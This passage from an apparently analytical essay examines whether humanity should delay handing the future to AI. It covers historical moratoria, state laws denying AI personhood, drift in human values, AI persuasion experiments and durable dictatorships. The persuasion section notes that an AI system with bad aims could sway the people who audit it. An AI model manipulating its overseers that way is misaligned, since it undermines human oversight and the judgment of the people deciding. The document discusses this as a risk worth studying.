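| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Soon lifted | Scientists paused voluntarily and resumed under US guidelines in 1976 |
| Research that makes pathogens more dangerous, 2014 | Soon lifted | The US government ended its funding pause after three years and ordered another in 2025 |
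| Genetic screening, 2013 | Soon lifted | US regulators told one company, 23andMe, to stop selling health reports, and allowed some again from 2015 |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | Made law | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a treaty followed in 1963 |
| Human cloning | Made law | Dozens of countries forbid the birth of a cloned child; the US has no federal ban |
| Heritable genome editing | Made law | Most countries with a policy forbid it; a Chinese scientist did it anyway in 2018 |
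| German nuclear power, 2011 | Extended | A three-month halt became a phase-out, which ended in 2023 |

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed, and both superpowers resumed testing before they agreed to the 1963 treaty. That ban lasted, but it still let them test underground, which was what they most wanted to keep doing. Germany's nuclear halt after the Fukushima accident restored an older policy. Its parliament had voted for a phase-out in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had delayed it only months before the accident.

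Human cloning is the closest example of a taboo that has held. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended a federal ban on creating a cloned child, to expire after three to five years so that Congress would have to reconsider it. Congress never passed such a law, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. Britain also forbids reproductive cloning but has allowed scientists to clone embryos for research since 2001. The taboo has survived patchy law because few people want a cloned child, so it is weak evidence that a ban would hold for a technology that, in Barnett's view, could make a country that broke the ban richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

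Heritable genome editing, meaning changes to embryos that their descendants would inherit, is a harder test because more people want it. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis and colleagues (2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and opposition among scientists hardened.

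An expiry date forces legislators to vote on a ban again, but it does not ensure that they reconsider it. The American ban on pregnancies from embryos with heritable genetic modifications is a clause in the annual budget that lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it since 2015. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

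Barnett adds a third route to an indefinite ban, regulation so strict that it has the same effect. He cites American nuclear power, where new plants are legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, the blogger Scott Alexander says California has in effect banned housing without a police state. He exaggerates the nuclear case when he writes that regulators prevented any plant from being built between 1975 and 2023. Dozens of reactors opened in those years, though utilities had ordered all of them before 1975.

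### Taboos that gave way

David Manheim, who argued for regulation in the same debate, accepted that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but did not believe that a policy everyone agreed was irrelevant would stay in place indefinitely. American rules on in vitro fertilisation support him only in the long run. From 1975, federal rules required an ethics board to review any IVF research before the government could fund it. The board's charter expired in 1980 and nobody appointed a new board, so for thirteen years researchers could not get the review they needed for federal funding. Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

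The wider taboo against IVF faded much faster, because private clinics continued without federal money. Many people who had condemned the procedure as unnatural changed their minds after meeting children born through it.

Sweden voted in a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear power, and its parliament set 2010 as the final date. In 2010 parliament instead voted, 174 to 172, to allow new reactors to replace old ones. Sweden still had ten working reactors and the engineers to run them. Research on gun violence revived in a similar way. The US Congress began to fund it again at the end of 2019, while leaving the Dickey Amendment in force. The revival was possible partly because a few researchers had kept working with private funding.

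In each of these cases the activity continued somewhere, so people could see its results and some experts remained. A global ban on advanced AI would aim to stop the activity everywhere. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that whether to lift one would become a culture-war issue almost totally divorced from the state of safety research. If nobody could show the public a working example, little would bring the argument back to the evidence.

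### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

No US state has banned machine minds, but several have already passed laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. The Regulatory Review counted at least nine states whose legislatures had introduced or enacted such laws. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee, which that count lists as undecided, followed in April 2026. Its law excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. FastDemocracy, a service that tracks legislation, records final votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 in favor.

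Other bills have made less progress. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action after 21 April. Ohio's bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), an AI system could not marry, own property, hold a leadership position in a business or bear liability under the bill. The Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* still listed it in a House committee in August 2026.

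The cause has supporters in both parties. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that a Democratic legislator in Kentucky was introducing a similar measure.

Most sponsors talk about liability and say little about minds. Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). He worried that a company whose self-driving car crashed would blame the software. A legislature could address that by making companies liable for what their systems do, whatever those systems are or feel.

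Some state bills cover AI almost by accident. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave a river legal rights in 2024, a state legislator responded with a bill to stop governments from granting legal status to nonhuman things. The Regulatory Review traces the bill's list of excluded categories to Utah's law. Missouri's *HB 2286* has a similar list, which places AI alongside bodies of water, weather, plants and animals.

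An article in The Regulatory Review overstates the effect of such laws when it argues that they close the question permanently. A state legislature can repeal them by an ordinary majority, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that litigates for animals, has challenged Utah's in court. But the laws contain no expiry date and no scientific review, and they apply equally to today's chatbots and to whatever engineers build in 2060. The article suggests a ten-year expiry, or a rule requiring lawmakers to reconsider after a finding by a body such as the US National Academies. It also points to Britain, which appointed a standing committee on animal sentience so that advice to Parliament could change with the science.

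Delaware's draft law goes in the opposite direction and would permit companies run entirely by AI, with no directors or employees. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that the whole act would lapse after 36 months unless legislators extended it, and that at the end of November 2026 it was waiting for them to return in January. If both kinds of law passed as written, permission for AI-run companies would come up for review within three years, but the denial of AI personhood could stand indefinitely without review.

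### Refusing to build and refusing to recognise

The state laws prevent courts and officials from treating a machine as a person, but they leave companies free to build a conscious one. A ban on building such machines would, over time, remove the technical capacity for a deliberate handover. Refusing to recognize them as persons leaves that capacity intact and blocks one route to a handover, in which digital minds gain votes and property and come to make most decisions. It does not stop an unplanned handover, because an AI system needs no legal standing to draft a treaty that a committee will sign.

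If the law refuses to recognise machine minds but lets companies build them, companies could create minds whose interests count morally while the law treats them as tools. In the survey cited by The Regulatory Review, 582 AI researchers gave median estimates of 25% to 30% for the chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a New York law of October 2026 bars chatbots from producing content that could lead a minor to believe the chatbots are alive or feel human emotions. The law protects children from manipulative falsehoods, but its wording would also bar a system from making such claims to minors if they were true.

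Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, write that a ban on developing systems that merit personhood might be "plan A". Their paper offers a "plan B" for what the law should do if such systems exist anyway. They argue that US law could give these systems fundamental rights and still require an off-switch that suspends a system without deleting it. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose personhood for AI. They don't dismiss artificial consciousness outright, but they think current neural networks are unlikely to have it, and their recommendations include keeping AI non-conscious. If governments followed that advice, they might never have to decide whether to recognize AI systems as persons.

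Americans also separate whether to build sentient AI from how to treat it. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports on surveys of 3,500 US adults in total, from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans. Yet 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 71% agreed that it would deserve respect. Evidently, some people who support a ban would also want to protect sentient AI if it were built.

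A 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works and which campaigns against superintelligence, found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it had been proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Campaigners often quote the 64% as a single figure, but it combines people who want to keep the option of building superhuman AI later with people who want to give it up. The institute's own statement of October 2025 kept the option open, calling for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

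Such polls also measure support for a ban that has not yet inconvenienced anyone. Alexander expects ordinary people who dislike AI to agree to a ban, then stop supporting it when it starts to interfere with their laptops or gaming computers.

### A world that does not want to leave

If a taboo did become permanent, the people living under it might be content. Toby Ord calls this kind of world a desired dystopia in *The Precipice* (2020), where he sorts the dystopias from which civilization could never recover by whether their inhabitants want them. In some, nobody wants the world they live in but people cannot coordinate to change it, and in others a small group imposes it on everyone else. In a desired dystopia, people want their world because they are mistaken about how far it falls short of what they could have had.

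Ord's examples of desired dystopias include a world that renounces further technological progress, which leaves it defenceless when some natural catastrophe eventually comes, and a world that never recognises some grave harm or injustice and so continues it blindly. A permanent taboo on machine minds might produce either. It might also be extremely stable, since nobody inside would complain and the taboo would discourage the research that could show people their mistake. But Ord also mentions worlds in which people deliberately replace themselves with something far less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel, so a mistaken handover would be a desired dystopia too.

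Supporters of a taboo can answer that a people who refuse forever have still exercised their choice. Few people think a society that abolished slavery ought to keep open the option of restoring it, or that it lost anything when the idea became unthinkable. If handing the future to machines is wrong in the same way, a taboo that lasts for generations is the result of a good decision.

This is a fair point, and step 2 of the argument for waiting has to allow for it, because humanity might answer "no." But a permanent refusal, like a chosen handover, should come only after people have assessed the question while they could still answer either way. Abolition meets this standard, because defenders of slavery argued their case for decades, in parliaments and in print, and no later discovery could justify slavery.

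According to The Regulatory Review, when a reporter asked the sponsor of Ohio's AI bill how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered that humans bear God's image. That is a serious religious belief, but no evidence about AI could be relevant to it. Legislators in most of the states that copied Utah's list never debated AI consciousness separately.

Supporters of a permanent refusal are also making a larger claim than most of them intend. In the model of waiting, refusing forever loses nothing only if there is no chance that a successor would be good. With the original inputs, and with people certain to keep the option and use it well, refusing forever loses 24, the whole gain from waiting. Evidence that today's systems are unfit cannot rule out that someone will eventually build a good successor, but a moral principle could, such as that only human beings may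 govern human affairs. People who hold that principle lose nothing by the taboo, but they decide the matter for all their descendants.

Keeping a taboo open to revision weakens it, because a taboo withstands competition largely by stopping people from reconsidering each time a rival offers them a profit. British law on human embryos combines a firm ban with a way to make exceptions. It forbids doctors to implant a genetically altered embryo, but in 2008 Parliament gave itself the power to allow one narrow exception, for preventing inherited disease of the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Parliament used that power in 2015, after several expert reviews and by a wide majority, and the general ban stayed in place. A single legislature could do this with a vote, but ten powers, each with a veto, would have to agree on a procedure for lifting a ban on machine minds before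 they signed it, while they could all still imagine wanting to lift it.

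## Changes in human values before the decision is made

A ban stops people from handing the future to AI, but their values determine whether they want to and whether their reasons are good. Those who want humanity to wait expect a later, wiser generation to decide, so that decision depends heavily on how people's values change in the meantime.

Human values could change through reflection, as people hear better arguments, learn relevant facts or notice mistakes. They could also drift because of causes unrelated to whether the new values are better, such as fashion, rising incomes or advertising. Or they could freeze, so that no argument or discovery changes them any more.

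In the model of waiting, c is the chance that people accept a good successor and e is the chance that they accept a bad one. Only reflection makes the later choice worth much, because it raises c and lowers e. If people's values have frozen on this question, they give the same answer whatever the successor is like, so c and e are both 0 or both 1. If their values have drifted far enough, they may accept or refuse for reasons unrelated to the successor, which would make c and e equal. In either case, with the original inputs, waiting is worth no more than it was for the civilization that had learned nothing.

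Drift in human values is less of a threat than a freeze to the option of deciding later, because after drift a later generation can still reconsider the question. A freeze removes that chance only if it fixes people's views on AI succession or the habits of argument they would need to judge it.

### Telling reflection from drift

Attitudes to homosexuality have softened across much of the West within one lifetime. A liberal will say that people thought about it and corrected an old injustice, while a traditional believer may say that television and easy living wore down a moral truth. Both can point to real causes, since people heard new arguments and also lived in new circumstances. Neither can settle whether the change was an improvement without a standard of better values that the other accepts.

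Wei Dai's online essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* starts from the premise that people are poorly equipped to find such a standard. Every major moral theory has serious problems, people overrate their own competence at philosophy, and flattery or a plausible-sounding argument easily leads them astray. Dai doubts that more time to think would fix this, so prefers the name "long self-correction" to "long reflection." The hope that it might succeed rests on humans having "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" over very long periods.

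One participant compared reflection to finding the prime factors of a very large number. Someone uses the best method they know, finds 2 and 7, searches for a century without finding more, and wrongly concludes that the rest is prime. A hint about another factor corrects part of the error. Then a hypnotist persuades them that the factors are 2 and 2, and they report this just as sincerely. Another participant objected that a number has the same factors whatever method anyone uses, whereas on some views of ethics there is no right answer beyond what a good process of reflection produces. If so, the hypnotist is even more dangerous, because there is no independent answer to check the result against.

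The progress that gives Dai hope may also have causes other than reflection. One commenter attributed it to incentives, since public kindness is rewarded more when cameras are everywhere, and the rich don't need slaves when they can hire servants and use machines. If so, much of what looks like moral insight was lucky drift, which could reverse if the incentives did.

Even without an agreed standard, some evidence can help distinguish reflection from drift. If the same cause would have promoted the opposite view just as well, the change was probably drift. A change seems more like reflection if it went against the interests of the people whose values changed. These signs help in clear cases, but most large shifts in values have several causes and are harder to judge.

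### Lock-in or drift

In a June 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses value change to argue for handing the future to AI, responding to the fear that reflective AI systems would reach moral conclusions no human could like. The blogger argues that keeping human values roughly the same over long periods would take a "terrifying kind of lock-in", as if the ancient Egyptians had forced their values on every later society. If values do change, the argument continues, the people of the far future will seem alien to us anyway, so alien values are not a special drawback of AI rule. The blogger adds that values left alone will tend to change in whatever direction helps them spread, which need not be a good one.

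This strengthens the worry that waiting leaves the decision to people whose values differ from ours. Bentham's Bulldog also considers a partial lock-in, which would fix the most important human values and let the rest change. The reply is that people would still have to either lock in their values on the highest-stakes questions or let them change, and AI succession is surely one of those questions.

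The dilemma between lock-in and drift leaves out reflection, although the essay relies on it elsewhere. The essay recommends handing over to AI systems whose values change in response to argument, and does not count that change as drift. The blogger doubts whether humans can do the same, because people rarely ask what would be best and often go on doing things they believe are wrong. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people behave, which evidence could disprove, and it does not follow from the dilemma.

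The essay also notes that if humans did become more reflective, their values would still move away from today's. This is a decisive objection to the aim of keeping the values of 2026, but a much weaker one to the aim of having a later generation judge a successor well. Someone with the second aim has no reason to mind unfamiliar conclusions if people reached them for good reasons.

The time scale matters too. The essay is about the far future and mentions the difficulty of preserving values over millions of years, but the 88 years of useful waiting in the model's first example span only three or four generations. Over that time, some values would change a great deal and many would hardly change.

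A middle course would protect the process of reflection and leave its results open. Toby Ord, replying to Dai, describes something close to it. He thinks philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over three thousand years without any formal structure. He wants humanity to remove the traps it could get stuck in and then let the process run, ideally for thousands of years. Meanwhile, he would delay radical steps such as superintelligence until people knew the risk was low or unavoidable. He is wary of formal rules for the process, which might become a trap.

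But any protection needs some rules, if only against censorship and mind control, and those rules contain values. A society that prizes obedience to elders may see a guaranteed right to dissent as a locked-in foreign doctrine. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* pointed out that even a slow process with many participants might arrive at values its founders would hate. The commenter suggested tying humanity to its 2026 values as a safeguard, then conceded that past civilisations that did the same would have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

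Dai and Ord also disagree about the order. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and think afterwards. Dai believes humanity cannot be safe until the correction is mostly complete, because flawed people might permanently choose a wrong course or stop early out of overconfidence. So the middle course is a small lock-in. The case for it is that it fixes only what people would need in order to discover that they were wrong about everything else.

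### Robin Hanson's theory of cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson believes that drift is already far advanced. His *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver's reactions are good enough for the speed and the bends. The argument runs as follows:

1. Humans owe their success to copying one another. Groups with useful habits last, and others die out or adopt their neighbours' ways.
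2. This keeps cultures well adapted only if there are enough different cultures, and enough pressure on the bad ones, to make up for how fast circumstances and the cultures themselves are changing.
3. Three hundred years ago there were. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures changed reluctantly, the human population took about a thousand years to double, and war, famine and disease soon removed a culture that had gone wrong.
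4. Since then, those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single dominant culture of world elites. Wealth and peace mean that cultures hardly ever die. The world economy now doubles in under twenty years, and people admire activists who push through large cultural changes for reasons unrelated to survival.
5. So norms that individuals cannot easily vary by themselves, such as those about status and family, are drifting away from what allows a culture to last.

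Hanson exempts technology and business from this drift, because individuals can experiment there and competition is still fierce. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. He thinks some of the drift is a random walk and some is a predictable return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure and democracy and less religion, war and self-control.

He expects small, insular and fertile groups such as the Amish to inherit the world within a few centuries. They have been doubling every twenty years, and at that rate today's roughly 400,000 Amish would number about 13 billion in three hundred years. If their descendants kept their values, few of the people deciding on AI succession would be willing to consider it.

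Drift threatens the option to decide later if it makes people reason badly about digital minds. Hanson instead judges a culture by whether it survives, and a culture may survive very well while reasoning badly about such minds. Greater variety among cultures might help people notice their mistakes. Hanson also mentions a return of war and famine as a possible remedy, but it would obviously do severe harm and would not make anyone better at judging a successor. He writes that human-level AI would add selection pressure only if AI systems were free to evolve their own cultures. Giving them that freedom would come close to the handover that people are waiting to decide on.

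*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, written after its author heard Hanson speak in 2024, asked from whose point of view the drift is a problem. It argued that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that stopped having children, selection has worked as it should. Hanson answered that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it, and that Romans who liked their culture should likewise have wanted to prevent its fall. The critic accepted the worry but thought it needed no theory of evolution, because liberal societies have few children, illiberal groups have many, and liberals dislike where that leads.

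*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a blogger who interviewed Hanson, argues that Hanson's reasoning is circular because he wants to save parts of modern culture from natural selection, yet blames the culture's decline on its escape from selection. The blogger agrees that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that civilization will collapse. The forecast of collapse depends on innovation falling with population, and the anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks that universities and similar institutions have made innovation much less sensitive to population size. He would worry about a population of 100,000, but not one of several billion. Hanson replied that Boyd probably doesn't know the economics literature. Another critic expects a successful Amish population to change as it grows and to produce liberals.

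### What surveys have measured

We can partly check Hanson's claim that variety has collapsed with surveys. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. They converted the answers to 40 questions to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how far apart the country averages were in each of the survey's seven rounds.

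Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. On some questions, countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis who did rose from 32% to 49%. On others, they moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, Canada's average score on the homosexuality question rose from 0.49 to 0.74 and Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44, which widened the gap by half.

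It is hard to find a single world culture in these answers. Hanson could reply that he means elites, whom a survey of the general public mostly misses. Two of the results also fit his view better. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, which reduces variety within regions. The divergence has also slowed. Among 33 countries surveyed in each of three decades, values grew more distinctive from the 1990s to the 2000s, but not from the 2000s to the 2010s.

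The average change was small, with a typical country moving about 0.003 further from the world's middle value in each round. Jackson and Medvedev warn that other questions might have given another result, that the survey may miss groups such as indigenous peoples, and that the pattern may be limited to the decades after decolonisation and the Cold War. Wording is another source of error. University of Michigan's *Inglehart cited in story on perceived translational issues in World Values Survey* summarises an article whose author thinks that some large changes are partly due to new translations of the questions.

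Studies also differ on how widely values of personal freedom have spread. *Cultures and Persons* reports the political scientist Christian Welzel's finding that these values rose in almost every nation sampled, fastest in knowledge economies. *Emancipating Sexuality* also found a rising trend in survey rounds from 1981 to 2008, and its check against the next round supported this. Jackson and Medvedev instead found that support for the seven most divergent values held steady in Asia and Africa and rose elsewhere. They looked at fewer values and averaged them by continent, which may explain part of the difference.

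None of this shows whether people changed their values through reflection. Welzel found that growing wealth predicted a later rise in these values, and that the values predicted later growth. Security and schooling might help people think about the interests of strangers, or wealth might merely reduce the sacrifice that tolerance requires. People would give the same questionnaire answers in either case. The surveys do show that a country can move a quarter of the scale on some moral questions in twenty years, and that regions' values can diverge. A decision on succession in 2100 could therefore depend heavily on which region's people make it.

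### Advice from the systems under judgement

No earlier generation had to judge a possible successor while taking its advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI advice could be, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The experimenters compared the changes in ratings with those after a non-political chat.

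| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

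The AI systems' persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. They replied with 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the experimenters held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

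If true and false claims persuade people about equally, those people are not reflecting well, even if they happen to reach the right view. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that accurate information, supplied in large amounts, could leave people better informed, but accuracy varied widely among the models they tested. They also point out that the companies supplying the systems can decide which positions their models will argue for, and that a system with bad aims could sway the people who audit it.

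Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants rated the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, on charity, AI had got people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than canvassers had, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

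Applying these results to changes in values over generations requires several guesses. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policies, and people change their views on policies more readily than their idea of a good life. One conversation has little lasting effect, and nobody knows whether repetition would add to it. Ten conversations would produce a lasting shift of 19 points if each added 1.9, but only 1.9 if each merely renewed the last. Rival AI systems might also argue opposite sides and cancel each other out. On the other hand, the experiments cannot reproduce growing up with an AI tutor, and Ronald Inglehart, who directed the World Values Survey, thought that new values emerge when young people grow up in significantly different conditions from their elders.

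AI systems also influence people outside such experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite findings that AI can shift voters' preferences (Lin and colleagues, 2025) and change moral stances (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). They also cite Yousefi and Madsen's work on how chatbots shape political attitudes without being told to persuade.

Evidence that assistants are making opinions uniform is much thinner. One of Dai's commenters fears that moral progress depends on many people with different blind spots correcting one another, and that a few AI systems could come to dominate the exchange. The comment offers no data, but arithmetic supports the concern. If 101 communities judge a successor independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, a majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow one assistant that is right 60% of the time, that falls to 60%. But if each community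 has only a 40% chance of being right, an independent majority will be right about 2% of the time, and a shared assistant might improve their odds.

### Refusing a good successor and accepting a bad one

Changes in values could lead people to wrongly reject an AI successor or wrongly accept one. A world of pious farmers might refuse any machine successor, however wise or happy it was. People who had grown up taking advice from AI systems might accept a successor without checking whether it deserved the role, because deferring to AI had come to seem natural.

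Persuasion that works regardless of a successor's merit makes people more likely to accept both good and bad successors. If it raised both chances by ten percentage points, and the option were certain to survive, the value of waiting would rise by 1 with the original inputs but fall by 6 if a bad successor were worth −100. Such persuasion makes waiting more valuable only if an immediate gamble on a successor is already better than permanent human control, so people who would refuse that gamble today should want to protect later generations from it.

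If step 3 of the argument for waiting is true, humanity can refuse successors many times, but a single wrong acceptance would be final. If each generation had an independent 10% chance of making that mistake, the cumulative chance would be 41% after five generations and 88% after twenty. If reflection halved the risk with every generation, the cumulative chance would level off at about 19%.

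## Stable totalitarian rule

A dictatorship can take the decision about AI succession away from people with sound values, because what they want no longer affects what happens. Most dictatorships eventually fall, and the decision then passes to someone else. The threat to humanity's option of deciding later is stable totalitarianism, meaning total rule that nobody inside or outside can end any longer. Whether it is possible depends on why dictatorships have fallen so far and how many of those causes would remain in a world with advanced AI.

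### Why the largest totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan took up this question in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He reserves the word "totalitarian" for regimes that try to remake human nature, as those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao did, and that turn to mass terror because people resist. Ordinary authoritarian governments demand much less of people, and have often lasted a long time.

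Caplan borrows from George Orwell's *1984* a list of four ways a ruling group can fall: conquest, a revolt of the masses, a strong and discontented middle group, or its own loss of the will to govern. In Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China, he sees mainly conquest and loss of will. Conquest ended Nazi Germany after less than thirteen years. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive policy than he did, so a more cautious Hitler would probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their regimes ran into trouble only when others had to replace them.

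Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, released most of the slave labourers and allowed writers such as Solzhenitsyn to publish. Party members who had believed in Stalin heard from their own leaders that he had been a tyrant. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev suppressed this discussion, but as they aged they ran short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years. In 1985 they appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms escalated, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao died in 1976, in effect privatised farming, and left the country authoritarian but no longer totalitarian.

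Caplan argues that these systems changed because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to the old policies, not because the systems did not work, as many people in the West believe. Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the Politburo could have saved the Soviet Union by considering only hard-liners for leader in 1985.

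Evidence from a wider range of regimes supports Caplan's emphasis on insiders but not his dismissal of economics. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes of every kind between 1789 and 2016. Coups and changes steered by incumbents were the most common endings. But regimes were also more likely to break down in countries that were poor or had slow or shrinking economies, and poverty was strongly related to popular uprisings. Totalitarian regimes may have been an exception because terror stopped hungry people from acting. Caplan may also be drawing too much from two countries.

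He blames the loss of will mainly on the example of other countries. Senior officials saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and stopped believing in their own system. A regime can protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But a country that cannot borrow ideas from abroad falls behind, until its neighbours can remove its rulers at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no other countries to envy or fall behind. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in *1984*, would nearly escape it too, provided that none of them broke up or liberalised.

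Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of countries never fell, and raise it to 25% if only one country remained. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20% chance. In a post on Econlib (2008), he called the danger more likely than most people think, but added that he had never lost sleep over the idea that campaigns against climate change or asteroids would end in tyranny. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on socially useful careers, gives a figure below 1%, based on a calculation it describes as highly simplified.

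If Caplan's 5% were spread evenly over the thousand years, it would add about 0.005 percentage points to the annual risk of foreclosure. Each of the five threats in the model of waiting had an annual risk of 0.2%, forty times higher. At that rate, stable tyranny would barely affect the case for waiting. It could matter much more if AI concentrated the risk in a few decades.

### How long dictatorships last

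In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz identified the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They define a regime as a leadership group and its formal or informal rules about who may lead, so a regime can outlive its ruler. When assassins killed President Sadat of Egypt, another officer from his inner circle took over and the regime continued.

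These regimes ruled for 4,587 years in total. If all 280 had fallen by the end of the period, the rate would be about 6% a year, but some were still in power, so the true rate is lower. The number of regimes also depends heavily on how a new regime is defined. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Across the same countries and years, Djuve and colleagues find 925 regimes, including democracies, while Geddes and colleagues find 487.

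A yearly risk of 5% is therefore a reasonable starting point. If the risk stayed constant, a regime's chances would be as follows:

| Yearly chance of falling | Survives 25 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
| 1% | 78% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

To go from a 0.6% chance of surviving a century to a 90% chance, rulers would have to eliminate 98% of their yearly risk of losing power. If AI removed half of that risk, the chance would be only 8%, and if it removed nine tenths, the chance would be 61%. A regime that had dealt with revolts, coups and succession would still be fragile if foreign conquest alone posed a risk of a few percentage points a year.

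Historical averages cannot rule out a few very durable regimes, though, especially if the technology that would make them durable is new. Suppose that one regime in twenty has a 0.1% risk of falling each year and the rest have a 5% risk. About 5% of all regimes would then survive a century, and nearly nine in ten of the survivors would be of the durable kind.

The fall of a regime doesn't always bring democracy, either. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and that more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. If each regime had a 6% chance of falling each year, and only half of those falls led to democracy, a country would have about a 5% chance of remaining autocratic for a century, compared with a 0.2% chance that a single regime would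 last that long. Preliminary evidence from the same data suggests that democracy is less likely after highly personal dictatorships, such as Gaddafi's in Libya, and after regimes that ended in violence.

### How AI could weaken each cause

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Romania's army changed sides on 22 December 1989, and a firing squad shot Nicolae Ceaușescu three days later. If AI systems that obeyed only the ruler replaced these people, neither protesters nor a rival general could turn the army against the regime.

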